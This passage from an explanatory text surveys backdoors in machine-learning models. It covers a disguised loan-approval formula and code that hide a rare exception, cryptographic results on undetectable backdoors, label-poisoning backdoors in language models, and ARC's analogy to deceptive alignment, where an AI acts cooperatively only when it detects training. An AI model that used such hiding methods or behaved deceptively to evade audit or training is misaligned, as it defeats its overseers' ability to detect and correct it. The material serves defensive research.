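| C = B and x₂ | 1, 1 | 6 of 16 |
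| D = x₄ and x₃ | 0, 1 | 4 of 16 |
| E = C or D | 1, 0 | 4 of 16 |
| Output = E and x₃ | 1, 1 | 5 of 16 |

Nothing in this formula is rarer than one input in four. Christiano and colleagues extend it to n variables, where every gate still receives each possible pair of values on at least one random input in eight, even though the exception occurs on only one input in 2^n. In the multiplied-out version, the product x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ is 1 on only one input in 2^(n−1), so a monitor would detect when it switched on.

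As a program, the disguised formula is a short loop (with the facts numbered from 1):

```
def approve(x, n):
    ok = x[1]
    for i in range(2, n):
        ok = (ok or (x[n] and x[i])) and x[i]
    return ok
```

With n = 17, this code gives the honest lender's answer on all but one in 131,072 applications. It has no list of secret values and no special case, and each line is easy to follow. A reader who tried it on a few hundred applications would probably conclude that it was a clumsy way of checking the last two facts. An auditor could have this readable program as a surrogate, with 100% fidelity on every possible input, and still not see the backdoor.

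A tree for the same function tests the missed payments, then the income, then the other 15 facts in turn. It has 18 leaves, and the exception is an "approve" at depth 17, at the end of a long row of refusals. Rewriting the program as a tree therefore exposes the exception hidden in the loop. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might begin with some such rewriting, but they leave open whether formulas have an efficient defence. Many formulas, such as parity, have no small tree, so a seller could choose a rule that is impractical to convert.

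An auditor's chance of seeing such code depends on the extractor. One that searches for the shortest program that fits the network's answers would be unlikely to produce this loop. A method that translates a network module by module, as Zhang and colleagues do with the Discrete Transformer, would copy whatever structure the seller had built in.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about how well a seller can hide a backdoor. One applies to any model and assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography rests on them. Under this assumption, a seller can add a backdoor such that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with the backdoored model's complete description.

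Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one for this backdoor. In the loan network, by contrast, one triggered application and forty more queries reveal the whole pattern. The description may still show that the model has a backdoor, because only the inputs that activate it are hidden, not the mechanism.

Their other construction hides the backdoor's existence, but it works only for particular training methods, which produce networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. Under stronger assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish an honest network from a backdoored one, even with all the weights and the training data. In this construction, though, a single triggered input reveals the secret, because the seller activates the backdoor by adding the same fixed change to any input.

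Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, go further and prove that even a test with unlimited computing time can barely tell the two apart. If the first layer turns n inputs into m numbers, the test's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The result covers deep networks under three conditions:

- The first layer is random, and training leaves it unchanged.
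- The later layers neither shrink nor stretch differences very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Unlike the loan network's backdoor, theirs lets the seller change any input substantially while keeping the output almost the same. Nobody else can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are that close. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, a network produced nearly the same output for an ankle boot and a visibly altered version of it. A seller could use this to pass one item off as another, but the theorem doesn't provide a trigger that reverses an answer. The demonstration network turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers, for which √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the bound guarantees little at that size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate to future work.

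Extraction can't get around these results, because running an efficient extractor and then efficiently inspecting the surrogate is itself an efficient test. For the one-layer networks of Goldwasser and colleagues, this test can therefore do no better than guessing, whether the surrogate is a tree, a rule list or a program. An auditor would find the surrogate just as suspicious if the seller had trained the network honestly.

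Their result for arbitrary models has a more specific consequence for trees, because two small trees are easy to compare:

1. Take a leaf from each tree such that the two leaves give opposite answers.
2. Check whether the conditions on the two paths contradict each other.
3. If they don't, any input that meets all the conditions is one on which the trees disagree. If every such pair of paths is contradictory, the trees agree on all inputs.

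Comparing T with the 136-leaf tree requires checking at most 8 × 136 = 1,088 pairs and gives the auditor a triggered application.

No efficient method can convert both a clean network and its backdoored version exactly into small trees. If one could, an auditor could convert the two networks, compare the trees and read off an input on which the networks differ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody can find such an input efficiently without the key, and the clean network doesn't help anyone find the key, because the seller can generate the key independently of that network.

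If the clean network computes T, it already has a small tree, and the conversion must fail on the backdoored version, either because that network has no small tree or because finding one takes too long. The auditor learns little from the failure alone, since many honest networks don't have small trees either. This is consistent with the exact conversion of the 11-unit loan network, whose trigger is a fixed pattern of 16 values that anyone can find by trying all 65,536 possible patterns.

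The argument doesn't rule out an exact program, because nobody knows an efficient way to compare two arbitrary programs. Such a program could contain the seller's key check in a form the auditor can read. The auditor would then have good evidence of tampering but still couldn't write an application that passes the check.

A buyer can sometimes weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds small random changes to an input and averages the model's outputs. It works if the correct answers vary smoothly and the seller's changes to an input are smaller than the random ones. A seller who knows the size of the random changes can design the backdoor to use larger ones.

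### Backdoors that come from training

Most of the planted triggers in earlier sections came from doctored training examples, and cryptographic backdoors can't arise that way. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who put a secret rule into a model only through its training labels. A training procedure that installs the rule has learned it from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as well as the model did. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

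In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko tested two rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single position in the text. With a random pattern as the key, which made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance.

This is of limited help to an auditor, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which the auditor of the loan network lacks. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain. The theorem also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has one.

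Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively when it doesn't. Nobody plants the trigger in this case. In their game, f stands for a fully cooperative model, f* for the deceptive one, and x* for an input that shows the model that training is over.

The analogy favours the defender in one respect. If the rate ε at which the two models disagree were large compared with 1/d, they would disagree on many training examples, and training would correct the bad behaviour. ARC therefore thinks it reasonable to assume that ε is small enough for a defender with unlimited computing time to win the game.

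But the researchers don't expect the winning method to carry over to deceptive models. It trains new models on samples and relies on most of those samples not containing the randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on its reasoning about whether it is in training, and a new model trained in a similar way might develop the same behaviour. ARC also warns that methods which favour simpler or more "normal" functions may favour deceptive ones, because general strategies for pursuing a goal could be among the simplest. The same doubt applies to a bank that compares its network with a surrogate, if the surrogate is another network that learned in much the same way.

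The researchers are more hopeful about what they call mechanistic defences, which examine how a function computes its answer, as the leaf-depth test does. A mechanism that detects the end of training might be active on triggered inputs and inactive on almost all others. They admit they have few examples of such defences, and the disguised formula shows that examining each gate separately isn't enough.

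ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like its cryptographic construction. But trained networks are already hard to read, so a trigger might be hidden well enough without it. Developers can record the training data and every step of training, which gives them an advantage over the defender in the game, who sees only the finished function. In the construction for circuits, anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor, and ARC suggests that a full record of training might help in a similar way.
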